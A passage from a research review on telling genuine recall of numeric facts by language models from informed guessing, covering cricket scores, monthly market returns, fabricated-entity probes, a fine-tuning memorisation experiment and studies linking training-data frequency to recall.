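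ssp takes the extra right answers under forced recall as a sign that the models had some facts available which their caution had held back. Guessing explains those answers just as well. When Sol had to answer everything, it gained 25 right answers and 68 wrong ones, a success rate of 27%, which is exactly what the informed guesser achieves on the whole set. The corresponding rates for Luna and Terra are 19% and 22%. None of this rules out hidden knowledge (why a model withholds a fact or invents one is a separate problem), but the extra answers aren't evidence for it.

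The best evidence of recall is therefore the 17 answers that Sol volunteered, of which 15 were right. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ssp's write-up doesn't list the questions Sol chose to answer. Suppose Sol answered all ten match-winner questions by naming the stronger side, along with seven others on which a guess succeeds 60% of the time. It would then get 15 or more right about one time in ten. But if several of the 15 were exact team totals, guessing could not explain the result. ssp's script tallies the results by question type, and publishing those tallies would largely settle whether Sol was recalling or guessing.

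For the Claude models, ssp does report some results by question type. Under forced recall, neither model got a single team total, top scorer's run count or combined total right, out of 30 such questions. Guessing should produce less than one correct answer, so a zero is unsurprising, but it still helps limit how much the models could recall. A model that could recall 10% of such figures would score zero only about 4% of the time, so each model's recall of these numbers, at least when asked this way, is probably below 10%. The two-option questions couldn't set such a limit, because guessing on ten of them can easily give anything from two to eight right answers.

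Asking for exact numbers may still miss weak memories that a list of options would bring out. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' answers back to their training data, used multiple-choice questions on which blind guessing scores 25%. On entities that appeared only once in the training text, accuracy ranged from 53.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 68.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one, yet the models could not reliably produce the same facts unprompted. Some of that accuracy may again come from ruling out implausible options. To prevent this, a tester could offer Bulgaria's true total of 125 alongside equally likely totals, such as 118 and 131. A right answer would then require some memory of the match, but less than producing the number unprompted.

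### Tests on other sports

In *Medal Matters*, Choi, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with a similar design, asking 12 models how many gold, silver and bronze medals a country won at a given Olympics. The 596 questions covered the leading 20 or so countries at each Games from 1964 to 2022. GPT-4 Turbo gave the right number of golds 92.3% of the time and the right overall total 86.7% of the time. The study set no guessing baseline, and gold counts are often small enough for a model to guess correctly. The weakest model, Qwen2-7B, got 14.9% of golds right but only 4.7% of totals. If all of Qwen2-7B's correct golds were guesses, correcting for the same guessing rate would lower GPT-4 Turbo's recall only from 92.3% to about 91%, though the correction would be much larger for a model that was right a quarter of the time.

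These models are now two years old and the questions concern the most successful countries at the world's best-known sporting event, so the scores can't be compared with those for obscure cricket. The test does show how much the form of a question matters. When Choi and colleagues asked which country finished in a given place, no model got more than 40% right, even though the ranking comes from the same medal table. Asking "Really?" after an answer also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on medal totals from 86.7% to 67.3%, while the newest version of GPT-4o lost less than two points.

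Football scores are much easier to guess than cricket totals. In *WorldCupArena*, models predicted the exact score of 10% to 17% of matches that had not yet happened, so a right answer about a past match gives only about three bits of evidence that the model remembers it. Season points totals have a wider range, and Shah and colleagues used them for Spanish clubs to study the effect of a club's prominence. Small ranges are also a problem in basketball. One question that Haas and colleagues kept in SimpleQA Verified asks how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University in 2017–18. The answer is 25, but a college team plays only thirty-odd games a season.

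*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 26 questions about champions in baseball, American football and tennis. The model got none right, gave 23 wrong answers and refused three times. Ten of the questions were meant to be easy, such as who won the 2009 World Series (the New York Yankees). The study needed right answers to compare with the wrong ones, so it dropped sport.

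## Telling a recalled number from an informed guess

In the cricket test, the estimate that a guesser would get about 30 of the 110 questions right depended on assumptions about how someone might guess. For a long series of numbers, such as monthly stock market returns, anyone can calculate how often a guessing rule would have been right.

Without that calculation, a high score can be mistaken for memory. *Profit Mirage* (2025) asked language models about past share prices and market events, and took average scores of 85% to 93% as proof of memorisation. The models may well have memorised the answers, but the scores can't show this unless we know how well guessing would have done, and in finance guessing can score very high. In *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026), a conventional forecasting model predicted whether shares would be higher a year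 later with 97.6% accuracy. Always predicting a rise would have done at least as well, because shares rose steadily over the period. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) therefore scores forecasters by how far they beat an "always up" rule.

Subtracting a baseline is simple when an answer is either right or wrong. But a number can also be close, or right only in direction, and some of these results are much easier to get by guessing than others.

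### The market's monthly return

Kotawala's NumLeak uses four measures of accuracy for this reason. Its main series comes from a data library that the economist Kenneth French keeps at Dartmouth College, based on his research with Eugene Fama. The library's *Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)* defines the *market excess return* as the average return, weighted by market value, on US companies listed on the three main American exchanges, minus the interest on one-month Treasury bills. If shares return 2.0% in a month and the bills pay 0.3%, the excess return is 1.7%.

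Kotawala named a month and asked four models for that month's return as a signed percentage, with no search or documents. Each model answered for three random samples of 40 months between July 1963 and December 2022.

A guesser's score depends on how much the series varies. *Solution to Smart Beta Factors*, a worked finance exercise, gives the market's average excess return for 1980 to 2025 as 8.76% a year, with a volatility of 15.61%. That is about 0.73% a month with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, which is roughly true, four imaginary guessers would score as follows, next to Kotawala's pooled results. The 25-basis-point band is a quarter of a percentage point.

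| Who answers | Correlation | Mean absolute error (points) | Within 25 basis points | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.73%, the long-run mean | None | 3.6 | 4% | 56% |
| Repeats last month's return | About 0 | 5.1 | 3% | 51% |
| Knows only if the market rose or fell, and says +3% or −3% | 0.80 | 2.1 | 7% | 100% |
| Gives the S&P 500's return instead | 0.99 | 0.5 | About 31% | 95% |
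| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | – | 12% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | – | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.77 (one sample) | 35% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.29 (one sample) | 60% | 97% |

### Which measures a guesser can pass

Correlation, written r, measures how closely the answers rise and fall with the true values, with 1 meaning they move together perfectly. A guesser can't score well by giving the same answer every time, because a constant has no correlation with anything. But someone who knew only which months were good and which were bad would still reach 0.80. Correlation also ignores scale, so answers that were all exactly half the true return would score 1.

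A few bad misses can also distort it. In an earlier sample of 40 months, GPT-5.4 scored 0.70, but in the three pooled samples it scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.90. Haiku's three samples ranged from 0.24 to 0.74, so its pooled 0.57 is a rough figure.

The mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's answer and the true figure. Answers on the wrong scale raise it, and Opus and Sonnet have far smaller errors than rough knowledge would give. However, a model that is exactly right half the time and off by four points otherwise has the same mean error as one that is always off by two points.

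The share of answers within 25 basis points of the true figure is the hardest measure for a guesser to raise. A guesser who always gives the mean scores about 4%, and one who knows whether the market rose or fell scores only about 7%. Haiku's 12% is not far above that, so a vague memory of good and bad months could explain much of it.

The sign is the easiest measure to pass, and it adds little to the correlation. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, derives the link between them for bell-shaped forecasts and outcomes with averages of zero:

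share of correct signs = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For the four models, in the order of the table, the formula predicts 69%, 89%, 92% and 96%. The actual shares were 73%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The correlation therefore predicts the sign score to within about four percentage points, so the two measures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

More can be learned by comparing the correlation with the share in the band. GPT-5.4 has a lower correlation than Sonnet but more answers in the band. If a model's answers have the same average and spread σ as the true returns, its errors have a standard deviation of

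σ × √(2(1 − r))

For GPT-5.4 this is about 1.5 points. If its errors followed a bell curve of that width, only 13% of its answers would fall in the band, but 48% did. The same calculation gives 18% for Sonnet and 34% for Opus, also far below the actual figures. The errors must therefore be a mixture of very small ones and a few large ones. We would expect this mixture if a model recalls some months and guesses the rest, whereas a model that estimated every month the same way would have errors of similar size throughout.

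### Recall of a neighbouring series

Even a number in the narrow band may not come from the Fama–French table. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is far better known, and Kotawala found that its monthly returns have a 0.99 correlation with the market excess return. A model that remembered the index perfectly and gave its return instead would land in the band about 31% of the time. Because 0.99 is rounded, that share could be anywhere from 25% to 42%.

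The models know the index. Opus came within 25 basis points of its return in all 40 months tested, which no guesser could do, and Sonnet did so in 85% of them. Most of Sonnet's 35% on the market excess return could therefore be informed guesses based on recalled S&P figures. This is less likely for Opus, whose 60% is above the whole range. Opus also did equally well when Kotawala described the series without naming Fama and French, with 68% of its answers in the band both times, so its knowledge of the market's returns doesn't depend on the table's name.

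The answer key can also cause errors. Dartmouth's *Current Research Returns* says the library has changed the set of companies used to calculate its market return. A model that recalled the old figures perfectly could still get some of the new ones wrong.

Kotawala also tested other public series, and the difficulty of each measure depends on the series. US unemployment usually changes by about 0.1 points a month, so someone who knew last month's rate would nearly always be within 0.25 points. Sonnet and Opus were within that band for all 30 months tested, which by itself shows little about recall. Correlation is the stricter test for unemployment, and theirs were 1.000 to three decimals, which implies typical errors of less than a tenth of a point. Annual inflation varies more, and Opus was within the band for every month and Sonnet for 93% of the months it answered.

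The evidence from temperature is much weaker. GPT-5.4's answers for the average monthly temperature of the mainland United States correlated at 0.99 with the real values, which Kotawala counts as recall. However, the average runs from about 30°F in January to 74°F in July, so anyone who knows the seasons can achieve a high correlation. If a typical month differs from its seasonal average by 2°F, always giving that average would yield a correlation of 0.99, a mean error of 1.6°F and 20% of answers within half a degree. GPT-5.4's figures were 0.99, 1.8°F and 20%, which it could have produced without remembering any particular month. Sonnet had 36% of its answers within half a degree, so it may have recalled some months.

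The temperature test also shows how misunderstanding a question can look like not knowing the answer. In four of its 30 answers, Opus apparently gave the deviation from the long-term average, such as +2.1 for September 1998, instead of the temperature. Those four answers lowered its correlation from 0.995 to 0.45.

### Sibling series

A control series from the same source shows whether a model's accuracy comes only from learning what monthly returns typically look like. French's library has several series besides the market return, each measuring the difference in returns between two groups of shares, such as small companies minus large ones or highly profitable companies minus unprofitable ones. They have the same format and dates as the market return, but newspapers hardly mention them.

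None of the nine models, one of which refused every question about the library, put more than 15% of its answers in the band for any sibling series. Most of the siblings vary less than the market, so they are easier to guess. Based on the volatilities in *Solution to Smart Beta Factors*, a guesser who always gave the mean would land in the band about 8% of the time for the profitability series and nearly 10% for the one based on companies' investment. The highest score, 15%, was six answers out of 40 on the profitability series. A guesser would get at least six about one time in nine, so a few such scores are unremarkable among 40 combinations of model and series. The models did worse on series that are easier to guess, which makes the contrast with the market return stronger than the raw percentages suggest.

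Opus did show some knowledge of the sibling series. In the pooled samples, it reached a correlation of 0.75 on the small-minus-large series and 0.45 on momentum, which compares recent winners with recent losers. A model could reach 0.75 by knowing roughly which months favoured small companies. The control shows that a general ability to produce plausible returns can't explain the market results, but it doesn't rule out that the models learned the market's returns from news reports or the S&P 500 instead of from French's table.

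Kotawala also checked the answers against a shuffled series. Sonnet's share in the band fell to roughly 2%, about 19 times lower than against the real series. A guesser who always gave the mean would get 4%, because shuffled answers vary as widely as real returns and so miss more often. Beating a shuffled series shows that the answers depend on the question, but a sensible guesser is a stricter baseline.

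### Series and names that don't exist

A *fabricated-entity probe* is a question in the usual form about a team, company or series that does not exist. Kotawala invented five series, including a "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor", and asked eight models about 12 months of each. The three Anthropic models declined all 180 of their questions. The other five models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, gave a number for 295 of their 300. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, answered all 60 of its questions, although it showed no recall of the real market return.

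For those five models, giving a number is therefore no evidence of having stored it. In the sibling series, the Anthropic models also answer when they don't remember the value. Opus answered for momentum in 39 of 40 months, but its answer was in the band only once. It apparently declines names it doesn't recognise, and recognising a name is much easier than knowing its values.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found the same gap with research papers. Opus 4.7 labelled 14 of 180 papers as recalled, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them came within 0.20 of the published ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused every question about the Fama–French series but answered all 40 about the S&P 500, with only one answer in the band. Refusal rates thus partly reflect how each company trained its models and how a question is worded, so they are a poor basis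 for comparing how much models remember.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, studied invented names on a much larger scale. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked 21 models about the names. The collection ends in 2023, so some of the names may have come into use since. A tester with a table can more simply check that the source lists no such team or company, although the name may still exist elsewhere.

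Models treated invented items as real more often when the question assumed the item existed. Six widely used small models did so 16% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether the item existed, but 33% of the time when they asked what it meant. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting, the rate for invented events, works and places rose from 5% when asked about existence to 80% when asked about location. A question about a team's score also assumes that the match happened, so a probe needs to use the same wording as the real questions. Asking "Does this team exist?" would underestimate how often a model treats invented teams as real.

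Jung and Gonen propose using invented names as a stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined questions about invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare real names and at 0.322 with the rate for common ones. This supports using invented names to predict how often a model will decline obscure questions. The correlation doesn't show whether the answers a model gives about rare names are recalled. Part of it also reflects general caution, since the models that declined most often tended to decline more questions about common names too.

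A tester can also use the numbers a model gives for invented entities to estimate its guessing rate. The model can't be recalling these numbers, so the tester can compare them with the true cells and count how often they would have been right by luck. The resulting rate can replace the imagined guesser in the correction used for the cricket scores. This works only with models that give numbers for invented entities.

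### Ranking, reasoning and repeated answers

Kotawala asked Sonnet which of two months had the higher market return, using 60 pairs of months. Sonnet scored 52.5% on the 40 answers that Kotawala could interpret. A stricter prompt that forced a choice on all 60 pairs gave 55%, still close to guessing. The sign formula suggests that Sonnet would have been right about 94% of the time if it had compared the values it could recall, since the recalled and actual differences between two months' returns are as correlated as the recalled and actual returns themselves.

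This failure is mild evidence against informed guessing, because someone who worked out returns from knowledge of crashes and recoveries would find it easier to rank two months than to estimate either month's return precisely. But Kotawala obtained the result only for Sonnet, since Haiku refused almost every pair. On another series, which compares cheap shares with expensive ones, Sonnet scored either 66% or 39%, depending on how the software interpreted its answers.

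Asking Sonnet to think step by step made its numbers worse. Their correlation with the true values fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the share of its answers in the band fell from 34% to 15%. This also fits recall better than estimation, because writing out the reasoning would normally help with estimation. The result seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. The two findings may differ because of the facts tested or the kind of reasoning used, since Kotawala added an instruction to the prompt and kept the answers short.

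Sonnet's answers were also consistent. When Kotawala asked for the same months twice with random sampling switched on, 93% of the pairs agreed to within 25 basis points. But this doesn't show that Sonnet recalled the numbers, since a fixed guess would be at least as consistent.

The same objection applies to the concentration of GPT-5.4's output probability, which was greatest for the market return, lower for the profitability series and lowest for invented series. But the profitability series varies only about half as much as the market return, so a model that was guessing should concentrate its probability more for the profitability series. GPT-5.4 did the opposite, as one would expect if it had memorised the market's returns. Kotawala could measure this only for GPT-5.4, on 30 questions of each kind.

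### Recent months and older ones

If a model's numbers come from its training data, it should do worse on months that the data doesn't cover. Kotawala asked Opus and Sonnet about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, which were close to or beyond the likely end of their training data. Opus answered for eight months, with a correlation of 0.99, and Sonnet answered for three, with a correlation of 0.98.

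Sonnet's correlation is almost no evidence of recall. With only three points and no real relationship, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, occurs about one time in eight. Opus's eight answers are better evidence. The 95% range for their correlation is roughly 0.94 to nearly 1, and four of the eight were in the band. Opus had probably seen the returns for at least some of these months.

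Kotawala interprets the refusals as showing that the model's memory ends with its training data, but they may equally reflect caution about recent dates. Sonnet refused months from April 2025 onward while citing a knowledge cutoff of July 2025, so some of the months it refused came before its stated cutoff. A test that forced an answer for all 14 months would separate the two explanations better, though tests around the cutoff have other problems.

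For 30 older months, between 1926 and 1965, Sonnet's correlation fell to 0.31 and Opus's to 0.50. This is consistent with recall, since the training text presumably contains less about monthly returns in that period. But general knowledge of the period's markets would be more limited too, which could also make informed guesses less accurate.

Kotawala used these older months to check a claim about leakage. Sonnet's scores for investors' mood in a given month had a 0.74 correlation with the market's actual return, which fell to 0.02 after Kotawala controlled for the returns Sonnet recalled. Because the recalled returns were almost identical to the true ones, controlling for them would leave very little correlation whatever the scores were based on. The drop therefore doesn't show that the scores came entirely from recalled returns. In the older months, where recall was poor, the scores still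 followed the market almost as steeply as before. A model can evidently identify the Depression as a bad time for shares without recalling the return for any month of it.

### Training a model on an invented series

All of these controls rely on inferring what the models saw in training. Kotawala avoided this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on an invented series, so the training data was known. The series had 480 monthly values, rounded to two decimals, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5. The values were random and independent, so neither world knowledge nor the previous month's value could help a guesser. Even the best single guess would match a given value less than one time in a thousand.

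Kotawala trained versions of the model on text that mentioned each value 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, with filler to keep the total amount of text equal. For each of 30 months, Kotawala then compared the probabilities the model gave to five candidates: the true value, the same value with its sign reversed, the true value for an adjacent month, a value from another invented series, and a random number. Picking at random would put the true value first 20% of the time.

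| Mentions of each value | Times seen in training | True value ranked first | Average rank of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 13% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 67% (average of four runs) | 1.5 |
| 20 | 160 | 93% | 1.1 |

The second column differs from the first because the training went through the text eight times, so one mention meant eight exposures. Even eight exposures left no detectable memory, since 13% is four months out of 30, well within the range of chance. The results at five mentions varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

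At five mentions, the model ranked the true values first far more often than chance, but when it wrote the numbers freely, its answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the true values. Tests that rely on written answers may therefore miss weak memories. Kotawala had to use such tests for most of the commercial models because services such as Anthropic's don't reveal token probabilities.

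The model doesn't always score higher on ranking than on free answers. At 20 mentions it wrote all 30 values exactly but ranked only 28 of them first. Ranking is also much easier, because the model chooses among five numbers instead of producing one itself. The two tests measure different strengths of memory, and a low score on free answers with a high score on ranking suggests that the model has stored a value only weakly.

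When the model missed the true value, it chose the adjacent month's value more than a quarter of the time, which is the share that an even split among the four wrong candidates would have given. The model had therefore clearly learned values from the series. Kotawala also concludes that it confused neighbouring dates, but that conclusion needs some caution because the adjacent month's value was the only wrong candidate from the series. The model might have chosen a value from ten years earlier just as often if the list had included one.

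This experiment shows that a language model can memorise a table of dates and numbers well enough to recite it, and that repetition strengthens the memory. It doesn't show how many mentions a large commercial model needs. Kotawala used *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The training text also used the same question-and-answer format as the test, whereas in pretraining a number might appear a few times in different tables and articles, scattered among trillions of other words. Commercial models are also far larger than the one tested and may need fewer repetitions.

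### Guessers that can't remember

A calculated baseline covers only the guessing rules that someone thinks of. Researchers can also ask the same questions of models that can't know the answers. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering*, did this with ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained only on text from before the end of a particular year. They asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 was first published as above or below 2%.

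Arunkumar and colleagues scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter as more likely to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On quarters after their training data ended, three ChronoGPT versions scored 0.59, 0.66 and 0.70. These figures are imprecise because some come from as few as 21 quarters, but they suggest that a model with no memory of the outcome can beat chance. The researchers attribute this to associations with dates and eras. A rule that relied on growth before the year in question scored only 0.45, so a baseline that looks sensible can still be weak.

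Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them beat a ChronoGPT baseline after a correction for multiple comparisons. The baseline scored 0.48, answering each question with a version of ChronoGPT whose training ended before the outcome was known. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one with chance, by which all seven models would appear to remember. The lead of the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0.66, did not survive the correction, and ChronoGPT sometimes scored at least as high without any memory of the outcomes. Mistral-7B's score of 0.83 is much harder to explain as guessing.

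A question about whether the US central bank raised or lowered interest rates on a given date failed this check altogether. Models that couldn't know the answers scored as high as 0.79. Arunkumar and colleagues could not identify why, so they drew no conclusion from the question. Without the memory-free models, the modern models' scores of up to 0.95 would have looked like excellent evidence of recall. The method's main weakness is that the available memory-free models are small. A larger model might also guess better, in which case part of its lead would come from skill rather than memory.

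Another test keeps the model the same and changes the question. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a few economic statistics and asked them to forecast the interest rate a year later. They told the models to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff date three years earlier. They then repeated the request with the same statistics but moved the forecast date far into the future, beyond the model's release. A model that used only the permitted information should give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

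A convincing explanation doesn't show whether a model recalled a number or worked it out. Given growth, inflation and an interest rate of 3% in May 2005, Kimi-K2 forecast a rate of 5% for May 2006, citing the pace of rate rises in the 1990s. The actual rate was 5%. The model may have reasoned its way to that figure, or it may have recalled it and then produced reasoning to match, and the text reads the same in either case. If changing the date changes the forecast, then the forecast depends on the date, but not necessarily on a remembered number, since a model might also expect interest rates to behave differently in another decade.

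## How often a fact appears in training data and how well it is recalled

When Kotawala trained a small model on an invented series, more repetition produced better recall. Kotawala set the number of repetitions in that experiment, but for a real fact, researchers have to count its *exposure*, which is how often the fact, or the entity it concerns, appeared in the training data. They have several ways of counting it, and their counts can differ a lot, especially for numbers.

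### Ways of counting, and what they miscount

The simplest method uses a general word-frequency list instead of the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) looks up how common each country's name is in a list based on web pages, Wikipedia and news. This is easy to repeat and works equally well for models whose training data is secret. But it measures how often people write about a country, not how often they state a particular fact about it. It also doesn't distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the US state.

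If the training data is public, a tester can search it for an exact sequence of words or tokens, called an *n-gram*. The search misses the same fact worded differently and returns unrelated uses of the same string. "Buffalo", for example, may mean a city, an American football team or an animal.

Since a fact connects two things, it is better to count how often they appear together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often pairs of names such as "France" and "Paris" occurred in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at one time. Searching two trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. Counting pairs within whole documents is simpler, but the model may never have processed two names at opposite ends of a long document together. In this study,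 the whole-document counts were only about 6% higher.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used *entity linking*, in which software decides which person, place or thing a name refers to. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Many such documents don't mention Dante's birth. In a sample of 300 matching documents that the researchers read for various questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. So if 30 documents match, about ten state the fact.

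In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used the most thorough method so far. They marked every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, using hyperlinks, entity linking and *coreference resolution*, which matches phrases such as "the team" or "his hometown" to something named earlier. They then trained 12 small models on the marked text, so they knew which training steps included each entity. As judged by an AI model, at least 97% of the passages retrieved for an entity were about it, compared with 84% for a search on the exact name and 27% for a search that included nicknames and ignored capital letters.

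All these methods work less well for numbers, which often recur by coincidence. Suppose a page about Bulgarian cricket contains 50 numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 200. There is a 22% chance that 125 is among them, even if the page never mentions the match against Cyprus. Tables make the problem worse, because a page listing 50 teams and their totals contains 2,500 possible pairings of a team with a total, of which only 50 are correct.

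The same figure can also be written in several formats. A cricket score of 125 runs for seven wickets may appear as "125/7", "125-7" or, in Australia, "7/125". Revenue of $5.003 billion may be "5,003" in a table in millions, "5,003,214" in a table in thousands and "about $5 billion" in a news story. A search for one format will miss the others, and it isn't clear whether seeing a rounded figure should count as exposure to the exact one.

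Entity linking doesn't solve this, because a plain number usually doesn't refer to an entity it could be linked to. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question if the software found no entity in its answer, so we can probably learn little about numeric facts from their results.

A tester can partly correct for coincidences by also counting how often similar but wrong numbers appear. If 125 appears 40 times on pages that name both Bulgaria and Cyprus, but 124 and 126 each appear about 30 times, then only about 10 of the 40 are likely to be the real score. This works better for long numbers, which rarely recur by chance, than for short ones.

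### Kandpal and colleagues' experiments

Kandpal and colleagues asked open models trivia questions and compared their accuracy with the number of training documents that named both the subject and the answer. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Larger models also did better. On questions with over 100,000 such documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

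Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. As a check, people answered the same questions, and they did best on those with the fewest relevant training documents. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy shows that the questions were clear, but not that the answers were equally easy to guess.

An experiment by Kandpal and colleagues gave better evidence that exposure matters. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped questions by how many documents named both the subject and the answer, chose 100 questions from each group, deleted all of those documents for the chosen questions, and trained the model again. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly, so deleting the documents could lower accuracy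 only slightly.

This is good evidence that the documents caused the recall. It doesn't show how much each additional document helps, because the experiment only compared training on all of them with training on none. Deleting the documents also removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of the drop probably came from less training overall.

Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by document count gave nearly the same order in five text collections, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Someone testing a model whose training data is secret can therefore use counts from a public collection instead, at least for trivia. It is less clear that this would work for cricket scorecards, which a developer might include or leave out as a block.

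On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where R² is the share of variation that a fit explains). The paper's best-known estimate comes from extending this line: a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. The introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example of the scale needed. The higher figure is nearly six million times the size of the largest model used in the fit, so it is better read as a sign of how slowly accuracy rose with model size than as a forecast.

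### Page views as a substitute

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured exposure to a subject by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, which anyone can look up, instead of counting documents. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. This dataset, PopQA, is still widely used.

A subject's page views predicted whether models answered questions about it correctly, but not strongly. With page views on a logarithmic scale, the correlation was roughly 0.1 for a small model and 0.4 for the largest version of GPT-3. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so 0.4 is stronger than it sounds. Some types of question weakened the relationship because models could guess the answers. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, and they often answered "red"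 to questions about colour.

Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models larger mainly improves their recall of facts about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16% and GPT-3 got 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts, but they defined rarity differently and used different questions, so the two results may not conflict. Later results from much larger models suggest that recall of facts at each level of obscurity stays poor until a model is big enough, and then improves quickly.

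### What later training runs added

Both of these studies tested finished models, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed one model, OLMo-7B, through training. They tested saved copies (checkpoints) on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in which each fact's subject and answer appeared together. At 5,000 and 10,000 steps, frequency was only weakly related to recall. The correlation between log frequency and the probability of a right answer was 0.95 by 30,000 steps and 0.93 at 400,000.

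Even with a correlation of 0.93, frequency may not determine which individual facts a model recalls, because the probability of recall is averaged over groups of facts, which removes most of the variation within them. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact. For English, the best rule was to predict a right answer if at least 108 documents contained the pair, and this rule was correct 82% of the time. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done almost as well.

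The count was also ambiguous, since "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French. In several languages, the model correctly recalled facts that rarely appeared in those languages, apparently because it had learned them in English. Liu and colleagues found that such transfer was limited and occurred mostly in questions about names. A score of 125 is written the same way in English and Bulgarian reports, so a tester who searches only for English team names may undercount how often the score appears.

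Gottesman and colleagues could examine individual facts more closely because they knew when each one appeared in their models' training data. They compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, learned 8% of the facts that appeared between one and ten times in an interval and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. They conclude that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns or forgets.

 

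Gottesman and colleagues counted a fact as learned once the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and PopQA includes guessable questions about countries and religions. Their method would therefore count a lucky guess at one checkpoint and a wrong one at the next as learning followed by forgetting.

Recall may also depend on how a text names its subjects. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, those the model got right tended to come from passages that named both the subject and the answer explicitly, rather than with phrases such as "the 47th president" or "he". The difference was small except for the most frequent facts, and it is only a correlation. If the pattern holds for tables, a model would learn more from a scorecard that names both teams than from a match report that calls them "the hosts" and "the visitors".

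Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied *continual pretraining*, in which a finished model trains further on new text. They chose 100 people and places, some mentioned often in the original training data and some rarely, and trained three models on updated versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles. After each pass through the articles, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. The models kept getting better at predicting the text, but their recall of facts rose and fell. When they trained the smallest model for 100 passes on the main articles alone, its recall peaked within the first five passes and then collapsed.

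Mousavi and colleagues report that the models learned and then forgot facts about common entities, but barely learned anything about rare ones. The contrast looks weaker in their averages. At each model's best checkpoint, recall had risen by 7, 3 and 12 percentage points for common entities and by 9, 3 and 11 points for rare ones. The researchers counted an entity as learned when recall reached 60%, and common entities started much closer to that threshold, so the same gain brought more of them up to it. The training also changed only a small set of added weights, so the same forgetting may not occur in ordinary pretraining.

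### Combining topic frequency with model size

Smith and colleagues, who asked 38 models for scholarly references, combined exposure and model size in one formula. They fitted it to 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 24 topics:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public research database, and is a proxy for how often the topic appeared in training. Quality measures how accurate and relevant the references were, from 0 to 1. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle.

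The formula comes from an idea about how networks store more concepts than they have room to keep apart. Think of each concept as a direction in a space with N dimensions. With more than N concepts, some directions must overlap, and two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N. When the model retrieves one concept, it therefore also picks up a little interference from others. If the strength of a concept's own signal grows as a power of its frequency f, the model can recall the concept when

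f^b > 1/√N

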